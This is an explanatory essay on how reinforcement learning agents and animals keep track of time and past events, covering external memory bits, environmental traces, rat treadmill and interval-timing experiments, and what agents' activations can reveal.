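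The task seems to require the robot to work out whether it has met a wall or the cylinder, and then leave or stay. But the two objects produce largely overlapping sensor readings, so a single reading often isn't enough to tell them apart. A robot with memory could combine several readings.

The evolved robots instead react to both objects in the same way. They drive forward when nothing is in front of them and back up when something is. They turn left if they sense something on the right, and right if they sense something on the left. Near a wall, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers another left turn, until the robot faces open floor and drives away. Near the cylinder, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers a right turn, and vice versa, so the robot wobbles from side to side and stays. Nolfi got this solution every time he repeated the evolution. But the exact strength of each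 turn matters, because small differences accumulate and can let the robot drift away.

This robot doesn't have to remember which object it met, because the object is still in front of it. But in the interval task, the sample interval is over by the time the agent has to answer, so looking at the monitor again won't help.

Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, gave a simple model agent two tasks that seem to require internal state: telling objects apart, and orienting itself by sight while its sensory input was inverted. The agent succeeded with a controller that responded only to the current input. They attribute this partly to the agent's recent interactions with its surroundings, which affect what it senses next.

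An agent might not need memory to turn towards an object, even if its view is sometimes inverted so that left and right are swapped. In this invented example, one picture isn't enough to tell which way to turn, so the agent would seem to have to turn a little, see whether the object moves the wrong way, and remember the result. If it can turn all the way round, though, it can simply turn right until the object is in the middle of its view. This always works, because the middle is in the same place whether or not the view is inverted, but the agent sometimes turns the long way round.

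In some tasks, the agent cannot go back and sense the information it needs. Nolfi also describes a robot that drove laps of a small maze and had to signal whenever it passed the place where it had earlier found a black disk. The disk was there only for a limited time, so the robot needed internal state. Its network had two internal neurons whose activity moved slowly towards a level that depended on what the robot was sensing, such as a wall on its right or a light ahead. How far the activity had moved therefore reflected how long the robot had been sensing the same thing. This was enough to track the robot's location because its laps were regular. The two neurons would have helped little if it had wandered at random.

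### Giving the agent something to write on

In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Leonid Peshkin, Nicolas Meuleau and Leslie Kaelbling gave memoryless agents an external memory bit. The agent observes the bit along with its usual input and has two extra actions, one that sets the bit to 1 and one that clears it to 0.

In one of their tasks, a cart has to drive along a row of five locations from the unloading end to the loading end and back, but it can't see whether it is loaded. At the locations in between, it sees the same thing on both trips but has to move right on the way out and left on the way back. The agent can solve this with one bit of memory. It sets the bit at the unloading end and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading end and drives left.

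Peshkin and colleagues trained agents on this task with two learning methods, SARSA and VAPS, and ran each method 50 times for 1,000 trials. Most runs of both methods settled on the shortest possible trial. With one bit of memory, both methods also learned an optimal policy for the previous section's 11-square maze, where the best memoryless policy had earned less than a quarter of the reward available with memory.

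The methods' results differed when the researchers added a second loading place that led to a punishment. An agent sometimes went there by accident while exploring. SARSA penalized every action on that trial equally, and it did not reliably learn a good policy. VAPS penalized actions more if the agent rarely chose them, and it consistently came close to the best policy. So an agent with enough memory may still not learn to use it.

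Peshkin and colleagues point out that, with enough bits of external memory, the best memoryless policy makes the agent as a whole behave optimally. In principle, then, external memory can replace all of an agent's internal memory.

Seven bits have 128 settings, enough to count 100 frames in the interval task. If the agent can change only one bit per frame, it can't use ordinary binary counting, which sometimes changes several bits at once, as in the step from 011 to 100. It can instead use a Gray code, which orders the settings so that neighbours always differ by one bit: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110 and so on. An agent that sees the bits can move one setting along this code on every frame after Ready. At Set it changes an eighth bit, which reverses the direction, and it answers when it gets back to the start. This is the same method as the two-row clock, with settings of the bits in place of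 columns, and it would be only a frame late.

Learning to use this clock would be much harder than learning to use one bit. Each extra bit doubles the number of situations the agent has to learn to handle, so eight bits multiply it by 256. An untrained agent would also change bits at random and scramble its count.

It is debatable whether such bits are outside the agent. Peshkin and colleagues describe them as one of its two components, alongside the memoryless policy, and one could equally describe a recurrent network's hidden state as a notebook that the rest of the network reads and writes. The clearer difference is in how the two kinds of agent learn to use memory. Backpropagation through time can compute how changing what a recurrent network stored earlier would have reduced its error now. An agent that writes through its actions has to discover by trial and error that writing something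 down will help later.

### What a trace guarantees about the past

Most traces are not there for the agent's convenience. Martin and colleagues set out to describe mathematically how an ordinary scene can serve as a memory, and they start from the idea of an artifact. An observation o is an artifact of another observation o′ if seeing o guarantees that the agent saw o′ earlier:

P(O_{t′} = o′ | O_t = o) = 1, for some earlier step t′

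In the earlier example of a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark it, o is what the reader sees once the page is folded, and o′ is what the reader saw before folding it.

Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns the agent's history H, a list of its recent observations and actions. If H contains an artifact and the observation that it guarantees, deleting that earlier observation loses nothing that would help to predict the next one. With H′ for the shortened history,

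I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof splits the information in the full history into two parts:

I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′) + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t−k} | H′)

The second part is what the deleted observation, from k steps back, adds to the rest of the history. The rest still includes the folded page, which implies the unfolded one, so the second part is zero. Repeating the argument removes one observation per artifact, as long as each artifact guarantees a different observation.

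The upper row of the two-row clock fits this theorem exactly. When the gaze is at column 15, the Ready cue must have flashed 15 frames earlier, so a list of past observations can omit the cue. The lower row fits less well because a position there shows how much time is left but not when Ready flashed. It is still just as useful to the agent, so a trace can be good for choosing actions even when it is a poor record of the past.

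The requirement of certainty also excludes most of the information the trained feedforward agent used. The agent's gaze varied from trial to trial, so a given gaze position made some elapsed times more likely than others without making any of them certain. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a more general theory would cover partial information, and they leave that theory to future work.

In another respect, the definition is too broad. If every episode in a maze begins on the same distinctive square, any other view guarantees that the agent saw that square earlier. The definition therefore counts all these other views as artifacts, even though the agent can learn from them only that it saw the starting square, which is true in every episode.

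### A path on the floor

Martin and colleagues then ask whether smaller agents can perform as well as larger ones when traces are visible. They measure an agent's size, or "capacity", by the number of weights it learns, and they train agents of various sizes with and without a trace. If a smaller agent with the trace does at least as well as a larger one without it, they conclude that the smaller agent has externalised memory.

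The agents search a grid of 13 by 13 cells for a goal at an unknown location. Each cell is an image of 8 by 8 pixels, a tenth of them black in a random pattern, and the agent sees its own cell and the eight around it. When it reaches the goal, it gets a reward of 1 and starts again from the same cell. It gets no other reward. Some versions also have a painted path or other marks on the floor.

One kind of agent uses linear Q-learning. For each of its four moves, it estimates the future reward as a weighted sum of the pixels. The other kind, DQN (deep Q-network), makes the same estimates with a neural network of two or three layers. Neither carries any information from one step to the next.

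Martin and colleagues trained each agent with 30 random seeds. The linear agents reached the goal this many times on average, depending on their number of weights per move:

| On the floor | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
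| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Fading path made by the agent | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The result is clearest for the shortest path, where an agent with 16 weights that could see the path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights that could not. From the difference between the two, Martin and colleagues put the memory externalised at no more than 48 weights per move. But this figure depends on which agents are compared, because the 16-weight agent also did about as well as the 400-weight agent with no path, a difference of 384 weights.

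With the path, an agent needs few weights because it only has to react to lines. In an open grid, a shortest path never runs in more than two directions, so a rule such as "go right on a horizontal line and down on a vertical one" leads to the goal. Without a path, an agent needs about 169 weights per move to give each of the 169 cells its own value.

The misleading path heads towards the goal and then veers off, and the random path is the track of a random walk. Neither helped the smallest agents much. But among larger agents, one with 400 weights and the misleading path did better than one with 576 weights and no path, and almost as well as one that could see the shortest path. Landmarks such as circles and squares also helped. As Martin and colleagues argue, these agents can't simply have been following the path. More likely, any large mark made the cells easier to tell apart.

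The gains were smaller for DQN. With the shortest path, a three-layer network with 16 units per layer reached the goal 4,313 times. Without a path, a network twice as wide reached it 4,179 times. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Fewer weights or less memory?

None of these agents had any internal memory, so the surroundings can't have replaced it. The path reduced the number of weights that the agents needed, and weights hold what all episodes have in common. The route to the goal was the same in every episode, so an agent could store it in its weights. Martin and colleagues describe artifacts as episodic memories that reduce procedural memory. The result doesn't show whether a trace can replace an LSTM's cell state, which holds information specific to the current episode.

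The number of weights is not even the only thing that changes from one linear agent to the next. Because there is one weight per pixel, an agent with fewer weights also sees less. With 576 weights it sees all nine cells, with 64 only its own, and with 16 only the middle quarter of its own. When a tenth of the pixels are black, a patch of 16 is completely blank with probability 0.9^16, or about 0.19, so without a path some 31 of the 169 cells should look identical to the smallest agent. With 64 pixels, fewer than one cell in the whole grid should be blank. The smallest agent's trouble may therefore come largely from poor eyesight. (DQN avoids this problem, since networks of every size see the full picture, and there the effect was much weaker.)

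It is also hard to regard the painted paths as the agent's memory, because the designer drew them. An agent sees the path in a cell as clearly on its first visit as on its hundredth, and the path leads to a goal that the agent may never have reached. Martin and colleagues compare their paths with criteria that philosophers have used for external memory. The fixed paths fail one of these, which is that a memory can change. Martin and colleagues suggest that the criteria may need refining, since the paths help the agent all the same. But a street sign also helps a stranger, and it is not a record of anywhere the stranger has been.

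The fading path is a fairer test, in which the agent draws a line behind it as it moves and the program gradually erases the line. On each step the program picks 300 of the map's 10,816 pixels and erases marks there with a probability of a quarter, so a mark lasts about 144 steps on average. The agent gets no reward for leaving marks or following them. Martin and colleagues used only linear agents for this test because DQN, which learns from a store of old experiences, failed to learn while the floor kept changing.

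Agents of every size did better with the fading path than without it, but most improved only slightly. The test for externalised memory succeeded in one case, where an agent with 256 weights and the path beat an agent with 400 weights and no path. That result was partly luck, because without a path the 400-weight agent did worse than the 256-weight one. With 256 weights, the agent with the path reached the goal 757 more times than the agent without it, with a standard error of about 530. Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence for the 400-weight agent, but the only larger agent without a path, which had 576 weights, reached the goal slightly more often than the 400-weight agent did with one.

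The longest direct route across the grid takes 24 steps, so a mark usually lasts much longer than a successful trip. If marks stay on the floor when a new episode begins, the agent can follow the tracks of its earlier successes, as ants follow a trail to food. The agent would have created this external storage itself, but the marks would again store the way to the goal, not something that happened in the current episode.

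### Was there earlier evidence?

Martin and colleagues write that before their work, empirical evidence that reinforcement learning agents can use the environment as memory "remains absent". This is too strong, because Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent learned to keep time with its gaze seven years earlier, a case of autostigmergy. In 2021, Déletang and colleagues also showed that a memoryless agent turned the wrong way when they pushed it to the other side of its corridor. Martin and colleagues cite neither study. They do cite Peshkin and colleagues, but distinguish their own work from that study because its agents had explicit memory bits to manipulate.

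The timing result is also better evidence than the navigation result that surroundings can hold information about the present episode. Fixed weights could contain the route to a goal that never moved, but not the sample interval, because it changed from trial to trial.

Deverett and colleagues did not measure how much internal memory the moving gaze had saved. They varied the size of both controllers, but their attempt to train agents with a still gaze failed, so they had no comparison without the trace. The idea for such a comparison comes from Martin and colleagues, who apply it to weights. For timing, one could train LSTMs with one, two, four and eight units, letting half of them move their gaze before Set and holding the gaze of the others still. One would then find the smallest network in each group that learns the task. If free movement allowed a smaller LSTM to succeed, the difference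 in units would roughly measure how much internal memory the gaze had replaced.

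## Do animals time intervals with an internal clock or through their movements?

The feedforward agent had to use its gaze as a clock because its controller could not keep a count. Animals have recurrent brains, so in principle they could time an interval without moving, but whether they do is an old question. According to *Before BeT* (2026), the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg proposed in the 19th century that people judge time by sensations from their own behaviour. In 1916 Curtis published an extensive study of the "strains and relaxations" that her participants felt while judging durations.

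### Two theories of animal timing

The dominant theory is that animals have an internal clock. *Time in mind* describes a pacemaker in the brain that emits pulses, an accumulator that counts them while the animal is attending to time, and a comparator that checks the count against one stored in memory. The theory explains how rodents behave in temporal bisection. If they learn one response to a 3-second signal and another to a 12-second signal, they choose the two responses equally often when a signal lasts about 6 seconds. This is the geometric mean, √(3 × 12), rather than the ordinary average of 7.5, so they seem to compare durations by their ratio.

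A more recent account of internal timing needs no special clock. *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior* (Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues, 2019) describes the idea that a cue starts activity in a network of connected neurons, and this activity keeps changing by itself until it triggers a movement. The counter in an LSTM works in much the same way.

The main alternative is the behavioural theory of timing. In *A Behavioral Theory of Timing*, Killeen and Fetterman (1988) based it on the observation that animals expecting food do other things while they wait, called adjunctive behaviours. A rat might usually be drinking five seconds after a signal and sniffing at the food tray after ten, so its behaviour can serve as a cue to how much time has passed.

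In this theory, the animal switches from one behaviour to the next at random moments, at an average rate λ. The nth switch then comes after n/λ seconds on average, with a standard deviation of √n/λ. If the animal switches every two seconds on average, the fifth switch comes after an average of 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Killeen and Fetterman also assume that λ is proportional to how often the animal is rewarded. If food becomes half as frequent, the fifth switch comes after an average of 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 8.9, so both double. But if the food stays as frequent and the animal has to judge 20 seconds instead of 10, it needs ten switches, and the standard deviation is only 6.3.

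The behavioural theory still contains a clock of a kind, a hypothetical pacemaker whose pulses cause the animal to switch between behaviours (Bizo and White, 1994, *The behavioral theory of timing*). Behaviour replaces only the accumulator. For the feedforward agent, the game program supplied the pulses, since the gaze moved once per frame.

If switches are random, an animal that starts a behaviour late should also finish it late, but should spend as long on it as usual. In *The behavioral theory of timing*, Killeen and Fetterman (1993) report that other researchers had largely confirmed the first prediction. Contrary to the second, late starts went with shorter bouts, so Killeen and Fetterman added a lag between each pulse and the switch it causes.

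Such results show that the behaviours follow an orderly course, but an internal clock could be directing them. According to *Before BeT*, it is unresolved whether animals need these behaviours to tell the time or whether the behaviours are a by-product of another mechanism. To find out, an experimenter has to interfere with the behaviours.

### Rats on a treadmill

Safaie and colleagues studied timing in rats with a motorised treadmill, 90 centimetres long, that carried the rat backwards at 10 centimetres per second. The rat had to wait 7 seconds after the belt started, then approach a spout at the front that delivered sugar water. An infrared beam 10 centimetres from the spout detected its arrival. A rat that arrived at exactly 7 seconds got the largest drop, and one that arrived too early had to run for up to 10 extra seconds. The program ignored the beam for the first 1.5 seconds, so a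 rat could start at the front and let the belt carry it away.

Of 54 rats, 40 developed the same routine. They started at the front, stood still until the belt had carried them to the back wall, then ran forwards without stopping. The ride takes up to 7 or 8 seconds, depending on where the rat starts, so a rat that runs when it reaches the wall arrives at about the right time without having to estimate it. The other 14 rats arrived earlier on average, had more variable arrival times and made more mistakes. Even well-trained rats were almost never correct when they happened to start near the back.

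That is only a correlation, since a rat that starts in the wrong place may also be distracted. Safaie and colleagues therefore trained new rats on versions of the task in which the routine no longer worked or worked less well, plus one version that made it work again:

| Version of the task | Rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belt speed varies between trials, from 5 to 30 cm/s | 10 | Arrived too early, especially on fast belts |
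| Penalty for starting in the reward area | 8 | Never as accurate as the original group |
| Wait of 3.5 s, belt at 10 cm/s | 7 | More variable, relative to the length of the wait |
| Wait of 3.5 s, belt at 20 cm/s | 6 | Less variable than with the slower belt |
| Belt switched off | 10 | Highly variable, and some showed no sign of learning |

The two groups with a 3.5-second wait give the clearest result. If the rats had relied only on an internal clock, the speed of the belt should have made no difference, but the rats on the faster belt were more consistent. At 20 centimetres per second, the ride to the back takes about half as long, so the routine fits the shorter wait. On the slower belt, the three rats that ran to the back wall and returned were more consistent than the four that stood still and set off from the middle.

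Rats that already knew the routine kept using it when it stopped working. When 14 of them had a single session with varying belt speeds, their share of correct trials fell by 19 to 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Six rats trained for weeks on the stationary belt learned the normal task no faster than beginners, although both tasks required a 7-second wait. This suggests they had no general knowledge of the duration, but they had also learned the stationary task poorly, so there may have been little to transfer.

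### Did the rats have no clock, or a poor one?

Safaie and colleagues also simulated the task with two kinds of learning agent on a treadmill divided into five regions. The first kind could use its position and a single bit that recorded whether it had already touched the back wall. The bit served the same purpose as the row in the two-row clock, because an agent in the middle of the belt has to stay still on the way back and run on the way forward. These agents learned the rats' routine. The second kind could also use the elapsed time, and mostly waited near the front, just behind the beam. These agents arrived on time wherever they started, but the agents that couldn't use elapsed time, like trained rats, arrived too early if they started in the middle.

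The rats thus behaved like the agents without a clock. But the simulated clock was perfect, and a rat with an inaccurate one might well prefer to use the wall, even if it could time 7 seconds internally, because the wall might let it do so more accurately and with less effort.

The results don't quite support Safaie and colleagues' conclusion that the rats were unable to use a purely internal representation of time, because the altered tasks differed from the original in other ways too. With the belt off, for instance, arriving early led to noise and a longer wait in the light instead of extra running, so the rats had less reason to be accurate. On the slow belt, the rats that set off from the middle may have judged the time internally or used their position between the walls. The experiments do show that rats time several seconds much better when they can use their surroundings as part of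 a routine.

Safaie and colleagues mention earlier work in which switching off the striatum, a brain region involved in controlling movement, made rats less accurate on a similar task. They suggest that the striatum may gather the sensory information that guides the rat's actions. If so, brain damage can disturb an animal's timing even when the animal uses the wall to time the interval.

### Movements that predict a judgement

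The treadmill task requires rats to move across space, which may encourage them to solve it by moving. In *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration*, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2014) used a task in which the animal only has to judge a duration. Three rats and a mouse heard two tones between 0.6 and 2.4 seconds apart. They then went to a left port if the interval was longer than 1.5 seconds and a right port if it was shorter. They could move freely between the tones, and an overhead camera tracked their heads.

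Each animal developed its own path and repeated it closely from day to day. For intervals near 1.5 seconds, two of the rats moved differently before judging an interval long than before judging the same interval short. The difference often appeared early. Gouvêa and colleagues could predict choices better than chance from movements in the half-second on either side of the first tone, before the rat could know anything about the interval.

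A statistical model based on the animal and the interval predicted 83.8% of choices, and adding the path raised this only to 84.5%. Many intervals were easy to judge, which left little room for improvement, and formal comparisons favoured the model with the path. But the movements revealed a bias towards answering "long" or "short" on that trial. They came too early to reflect the length of the interval. Gouvêa and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect the same pattern if they could sort trials by the speed of an internal clock.

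Safaie and colleagues describe a stronger result from an earlier experiment, in which rats judged whether a light had lasted 6 or 12 seconds. A rat's behavior when the light went out predicted its answer better than the actual duration did. They also describe rats that had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat slowly developed its own sequence of movements, such as pressing with the left paw, touching the wall above the lever and pressing again. Deverett and colleagues compare their feedforward agent to these rats.

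*Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, a 2025 review, describes rats that earned food by pressing a lever after a fixed interval. Some drank during the wait, and when they stopped drinking determined when they started pressing. They started later than non-drinkers when the interval was 15 or 30 seconds, and earlier when it was 60. Drinking therefore influenced their timing, but it wasn't the only cue rats could use, since those that didn't drink also pressed the lever.

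### Timing while holding still

If animals needed large movements to measure time, they should fail when they have to keep still. Gabriel, a rat in Gouvêa and colleagues' study, stayed at the central port throughout the interval and still learned the task. However, the videos suggested that Gabriel may have been making small up-and-down movements that the overhead camera couldn't measure.

In *Bidirectional Cerebellar Control of Suprasecond Timing in Rats*, Boven, Pickford and colleagues (2026) used a task that required rats to keep still. Twenty rats held their heads in a port while a sound played, and earned food if they left between 2.25 and 3.5 seconds after it began. On half of the trials the sound stopped at 2.5 seconds. On the others it continued to 3.5 seconds, so nothing signalled when to leave. The rats left after 2.45 seconds on average when the sound stopped early and 2.50 seconds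 when it continued, so they could time the wait without walking, grooming or crossing a treadmill.

The researchers then used a drug to suppress output from the cerebellum, a brain region best known for coordinating movement. The drug acted only on cells with an added receptor, which half of the rats had. On the trials without a signal, the rats with the receptor left 156 milliseconds earlier relative to those without it. They were also slower to reach the food, so a general slowing of movement can't explain why they left early. Boven and colleagues take this as evidence that the cerebellum helps to estimate time internally. But the drug could also have made it harder for the rats to hold still, or changed small movements that they used to keep time. Boven and colleagues did not measure movements such as whisking.

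Studies of other animals also support some form of internal timing. In an experiment reported by Chicago magazine, mice ran down a virtual corridor and had to stop at a door for six seconds. When the researchers removed the image of the door, the mice still paused for six seconds, and certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex were active during the pause. Varsity's *Music of the body* describes macaques that waited 800 or 1,500 milliseconds before responding, and timed the wait less well after a drug inactivated part of the frontal lobe. Rats can judge the size of their own timing errors, according to CNRS's *Rats can estimate their timing accuracy* (2022), though the brain mechanism is unknown.

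The recordings most relevant to the agents come from Jazayeri and Shadlen's monkeys, which reproduced intervals in the task that Deverett and colleagues copied. Deverett and colleagues note that average activity in the LSTM, aligned to the Set cue, closely resembles activity in the monkeys' parietal cortex. Experiments like this usually require the subject to keep its gaze still, so the monkeys are unlikely to have timed the interval with a long eye movement. But in their reply to reviewers, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Deverett and colleagues suggest that subjects who can't move their eyes may use movements nobody is monitoring, such as tapping a finger.

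A neural signal that changes with time may reflect movement. David Robbe, the senior researcher on the treadmill study, told The Transmitter (2025) that the first thing he learned from recording in live animals was that neural activity changes when behaviour changes. Gouvêa and colleagues propose recording neural activity and movement together, then looking for activity that still predicts an animal's judgement of time after movement is accounted for.

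The clock and movement explanations may also be less distinct than they seem. Safaie and colleagues note that people judge durations poorly when experimenters prevent them from counting, aloud or silently. Silent counting is internal, but it is also a learned sequence of actions performed to keep time.

### Do agents make the same errors as animals?

Deverett and colleagues found that the feedforward agent resembled animals in both its strategy and its errors. Their main evidence is scalar variability, the tendency of timing errors to grow in proportion to the interval. If an animal's estimates of a 10-second interval have a standard deviation of 1 second, its estimates of a 100-second interval should have a standard deviation of about 10 seconds. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average estimate, stays the same.

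Not every clock produces this pattern. If a pacemaker runs 10% too fast for a whole trial, its error is always 10% of the interval. But if each pulse comes early or late independently of the others, many of these errors cancel, and the spread grows only with the square root of the interval. With randomly timed pulses, the count varies by 10% when the average is 100 pulses and by 5% when it is 400.

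In their draft, Deverett and colleagues claimed that the feedforward agent's spread grew linearly, as in animals. After a reviewer doubted this, they fitted the curve a + bx^c and found a c of 0.7. Scalar variability would require a c of 1 and an a near zero. In their reply they also report that the range of plausible values for c lay around 1, and the final paper describes the growth as slightly sub-linear. The reviewer also worried that the reward rule had caused the growth, but this worry came from a mistake in the draft, which had swapped the names of two settings.

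The constant a matters more than the exponent c. Under scalar variability, the agent's spread would grow tenfold from the shortest interval to the longest, but it grew only from about 16 frames to about 22. The coefficient of variation therefore fell from about 1.6 to about 0.2, so the agent's errors don't follow the animal pattern even if c is exactly 1.

### A model of human answers

The model of human and monkey timing that Deverett and colleagues fitted to the agent's answers divides each trial into three stages:

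t_m ~ N(t_s, (w_m t_s)²)

t_e = E[t_s | t_m]

t_p ~ N(t_e, (w_p t_e)²)

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The subject makes a noisy measurement, t_m, of the sample interval, t_s. It then estimates the interval as t_e, the average of the intervals that could have produced t_m, weighted by how probable each one is. When the subject reproduces this estimate, it adds a second error, giving t_p. The parameters w_m and w_p are the sizes of the measurement and production errors as fractions of the interval. Because nobody can observe t_m, the fit averages over all its possible values.

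The middle stage creates the bias towards the average. Suppose w_m is 0.2 and the subject measures 100 frames. The sample might have been 100 frames, or it might have been 80 or 90 and seemed longer. It can't have been 110, because no interval in the task is that long. The weighted average of these possibilities is about 90 frames, so the subject answers early.

The fitted curve roughly matches the agent's answers, including their bias at both ends of the range. But the reviewer objected that Deverett and colleagues gave no measure of its fit and did not compare it with other models. Models of this kind are also hard to identify, because different settings and assumptions can predict nearly the same answers. The final paper includes a caveat about this.

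The model's errors are proportional to the interval, unlike the agent's. If w_m and w_p are both 0.2, the standard deviation of the model's answers should be about 20 frames after a 100-frame sample, close to the agent's 22, but only about 3 frames after a 10-frame sample, compared with the agent's 16. Larger values of w_m and w_p would widen the spread for short samples, but they would also pull the answers for long samples much further towards the middle.

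Even a close fit wouldn't show that the agent calculates a weighted average. As the earlier example with random steps suggests, the feedforward agent could produce the same bias by returning slightly faster from the far end of its gaze path. Another reviewer similarly said it was unclear whether the agent had arrived at its strategy for the same reasons as biological systems.

### Recurrent agents and human timing

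*Chronocooked* compared recurrent agents with human timing more systematically, by testing three parts of the scalar pattern. The average response time should increase linearly with the required time and be close to it, the standard deviation should increase linearly with the average, and the coefficient of variation should stay constant. The response time was when the agent first checked the oven, measured at six cooking times from 4 to 24 steps.

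No agent met all three conditions. The four larger recurrent agents all checked later when the soup took longer, but none consistently matched the cooking time. The spread of checking times grew with their average in both larger LSTMs and in the largest CTRNN. The coefficient of variation had a significant trend only in the largest LSTM, but a test on six cooking times could easily miss a real trend. In the bisection task, the recurrent agents' choices shifted gradually from short to long, as people's do. Even so, *Chronocooked* found no quantitative evidence that they timed like humans.

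The similarities to monkeys that Deverett and colleagues found are also split between two agents, and neither agent has both. The recurrent agent's activity resembles that in a monkey's parietal cortex, but the agent is far more accurate than a monkey. The feedforward agent has a bias somewhat like a monkey's, but it has no internal memory in which to keep a count.

Researchers often infer a shared mechanism from similar errors. Balcı and Toda (2023), in *Psychological and neurobiological mechanisms of time perception and temporal information processing*, write that similarities between human and animal timing suggest an internal clock that evolution has preserved. This inference is reasonable for related species, whose brains have a common origin, but much weaker for an agent and a rat, which share neither ancestry nor anatomy. Scalar variability is also a poor guide to the mechanism, since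 both the internal-clock theory and the behavioural theory can account for it.

Deverett and colleagues suggest in their reply that the similarities may mean animals rely on neural strategies with little memory. The treadmill results allow another explanation. Rats have recurrent brains but still used the back wall. The recurrent agent was equally free to move, but it kept its gaze near the cross and counted. An LSTM can keep an almost exact count for 100 frames. If a rat's internal count drifts over several seconds, the rat would benefit more than the agent from using its surroundings, however much memory it has.

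## What can be concluded from a trained agent's behaviour and activations?

Rats and agents can make similar errors for different reasons, and two agents can reach the same correct answers in different ways, so accurate timing is weak evidence of an internal clock. An agent without recurrence may still be affected by its past, and a unit's activity can change with time without the unit being part of a timer. To find where an agent keeps its record of elapsed time, a researcher usually has to alter the suspected record and check whether the agent's answer changes to match.

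### Accurate timing and internal clocks

Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent waited longer after longer sample intervals, although its controller retained no information from one frame to the next. An observer who saw only its answers could easily have concluded that it had an internal clock.

Conversely, an agent can pass a test of memory for events by using a clock. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) examines a robot policy called LTM-π on tasks in which a robot repeats a movement a set number of times. At every step, the policy adds to its memory one token, a list of numbers that encodes what changed since the previous frame. The robot could use these tokens to count its repetitions, but it could also stop when its memory reaches a certain length, because the memory grows by one token per step whatever happens.

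The researchers inserted a pause of 100 steps into the task. All 50 runs succeeded when they hid the pause from the memory, but only 7 did when the memory recorded it, and the robot acted too early in 32 of the 43 failures. When the robot fidgeted, which also added tokens without getting it any further, 15 of 50 runs succeeded. The policy had a detailed record of events but used it largely to track how much time had passed.

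### Feedforward agents and the past

Anyone who knows a memoryless agent's current observation learns nothing more about its next action from the agent's history:

P(a_t | o_t, history) = P(a_t | o_t)

However, the observation can depend on the history. In the two-row clock, 30 frames after Set, the gaze is on the target if the sample interval was 30 frames, and 40 columns away if it was 70. The agent's behaviour at that moment therefore depends on something that happened at least half a second earlier, so it is misleading to call the behaviour memoryless, even though the controller is.

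Some designs make the term even less clear by including the agent's last action in its input. A feedforward network with this input has a record of one past event. That record would be enough to solve the earlier two-state problem, where the agent could alternate by choosing the action it didn't choose last.

A task designed to hide earlier events may still leave some traces of them. In *MemBodied* (2026), a robot has to swap two identical blocks by way of an empty pad and then press a button. The swap takes three moves, after which the pads look just as they did at the start. A policy without memory pressed the button too early in 41 of 50 runs, compared with 19 of 50 for a policy with memory. The policy without memory still completed all three moves in 8 runs, compared with 31 for the policy with memory. Those 8 successes might be luck, or the blocks might have ended up slightly out of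 place, which would let the robot detect that they had moved. Putting the blocks in exactly the starting positions before the robot decides whether to press the button would help to separate these explanations.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studies language-model agents that save notes to files during long tasks, because the program running them periodically replaces the text that the model can read. The researchers copied each run just after the first replacement and continued it with its own files, with blank files, or with files from another task in the same environment. Blanking the files lowered the average success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and swapping them lowered it by 11.5. Clearing the text that such a model can read therefore doesn't make the agent forget, because its files still hold information from earlier in the task.

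### Activity that follows the gaze

The feedforward agent's hidden units respond differently to different sample intervals. Taken alone, this might look like evidence of a timer inside the network.

In the two-row clock, a hidden unit's activity can rise and fall with time even though the unit stores nothing. Suppose the unit's activity is 0.01 for each column that the gaze is to the right of the cross. During a 60-frame sample, its activity rises steadily to 0.60, and after Set it falls back to zero over another 60 frames. The LSTM counter in the earlier example produced the same curve, but this unit's activity depends only on the gaze's current position, which changes with time.

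If a researcher moved the gaze from column 30 back to column 20, the feedforward unit would drop from 0.30 to 0.20 on the next frame, while the LSTM's count would continue from 0.30.

There is also a general limit on what a feedforward network's activity can reveal. The activations h_t are a function of the observation o_t, so they can't contain more information about the elapsed time t than the observation does:

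I(h_t; t) ≤ I(o_t; t)

A recurrent network can exceed this limit. If its activations predict the elapsed time better than the current picture could, the extra information must be internal. To test this, a researcher might predict the time from the gaze's coordinates and the cue on the screen, then check how much adding the activations improves the prediction. Raw pixels would be a poorer baseline, because a simple decoder may miss information in the picture. For the recurrent agent in the interval task, the activations should improve the prediction a great deal, since its gaze stays near the cross until Set.

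### Units that track time in 50 agents

An agent's internal activity may track time without helping the agent to time anything. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) investigated this in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, using agents that mostly could not move, so their position could not serve as a clock. The researchers looked for two kinds of unit that neuroscientists have found in brains: time cells, which are most active at a particular moment, and ramping cells, whose activity steadily rises or falls.

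The experiments used two tasks. In the duration comparison, the agent sees one stimulus for between 10 and 40 steps, nothing for 20 steps, and then another stimulus for a different length of time. It has to indicate which lasted longer. In the working-memory task, it sees a stimulus on the left or right, waits 40 steps, and has to choose the other side. Only the duration comparison requires the agent to measure time.

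Lin and colleagues trained 50 agents on each task, each with an LSTM of 128 units. Once the agents had reached almost 100% accuracy, the researchers stopped all learning and recorded the units over 5,000 trials. They counted a unit as a ramping cell if a straight line fitted its average activity with a correlation of at least 0.9. They counted it as a time cell if its average activity carried more information about time than 99% of shuffled versions of the same data. Both kinds also had to behave consistently from trial to trial.

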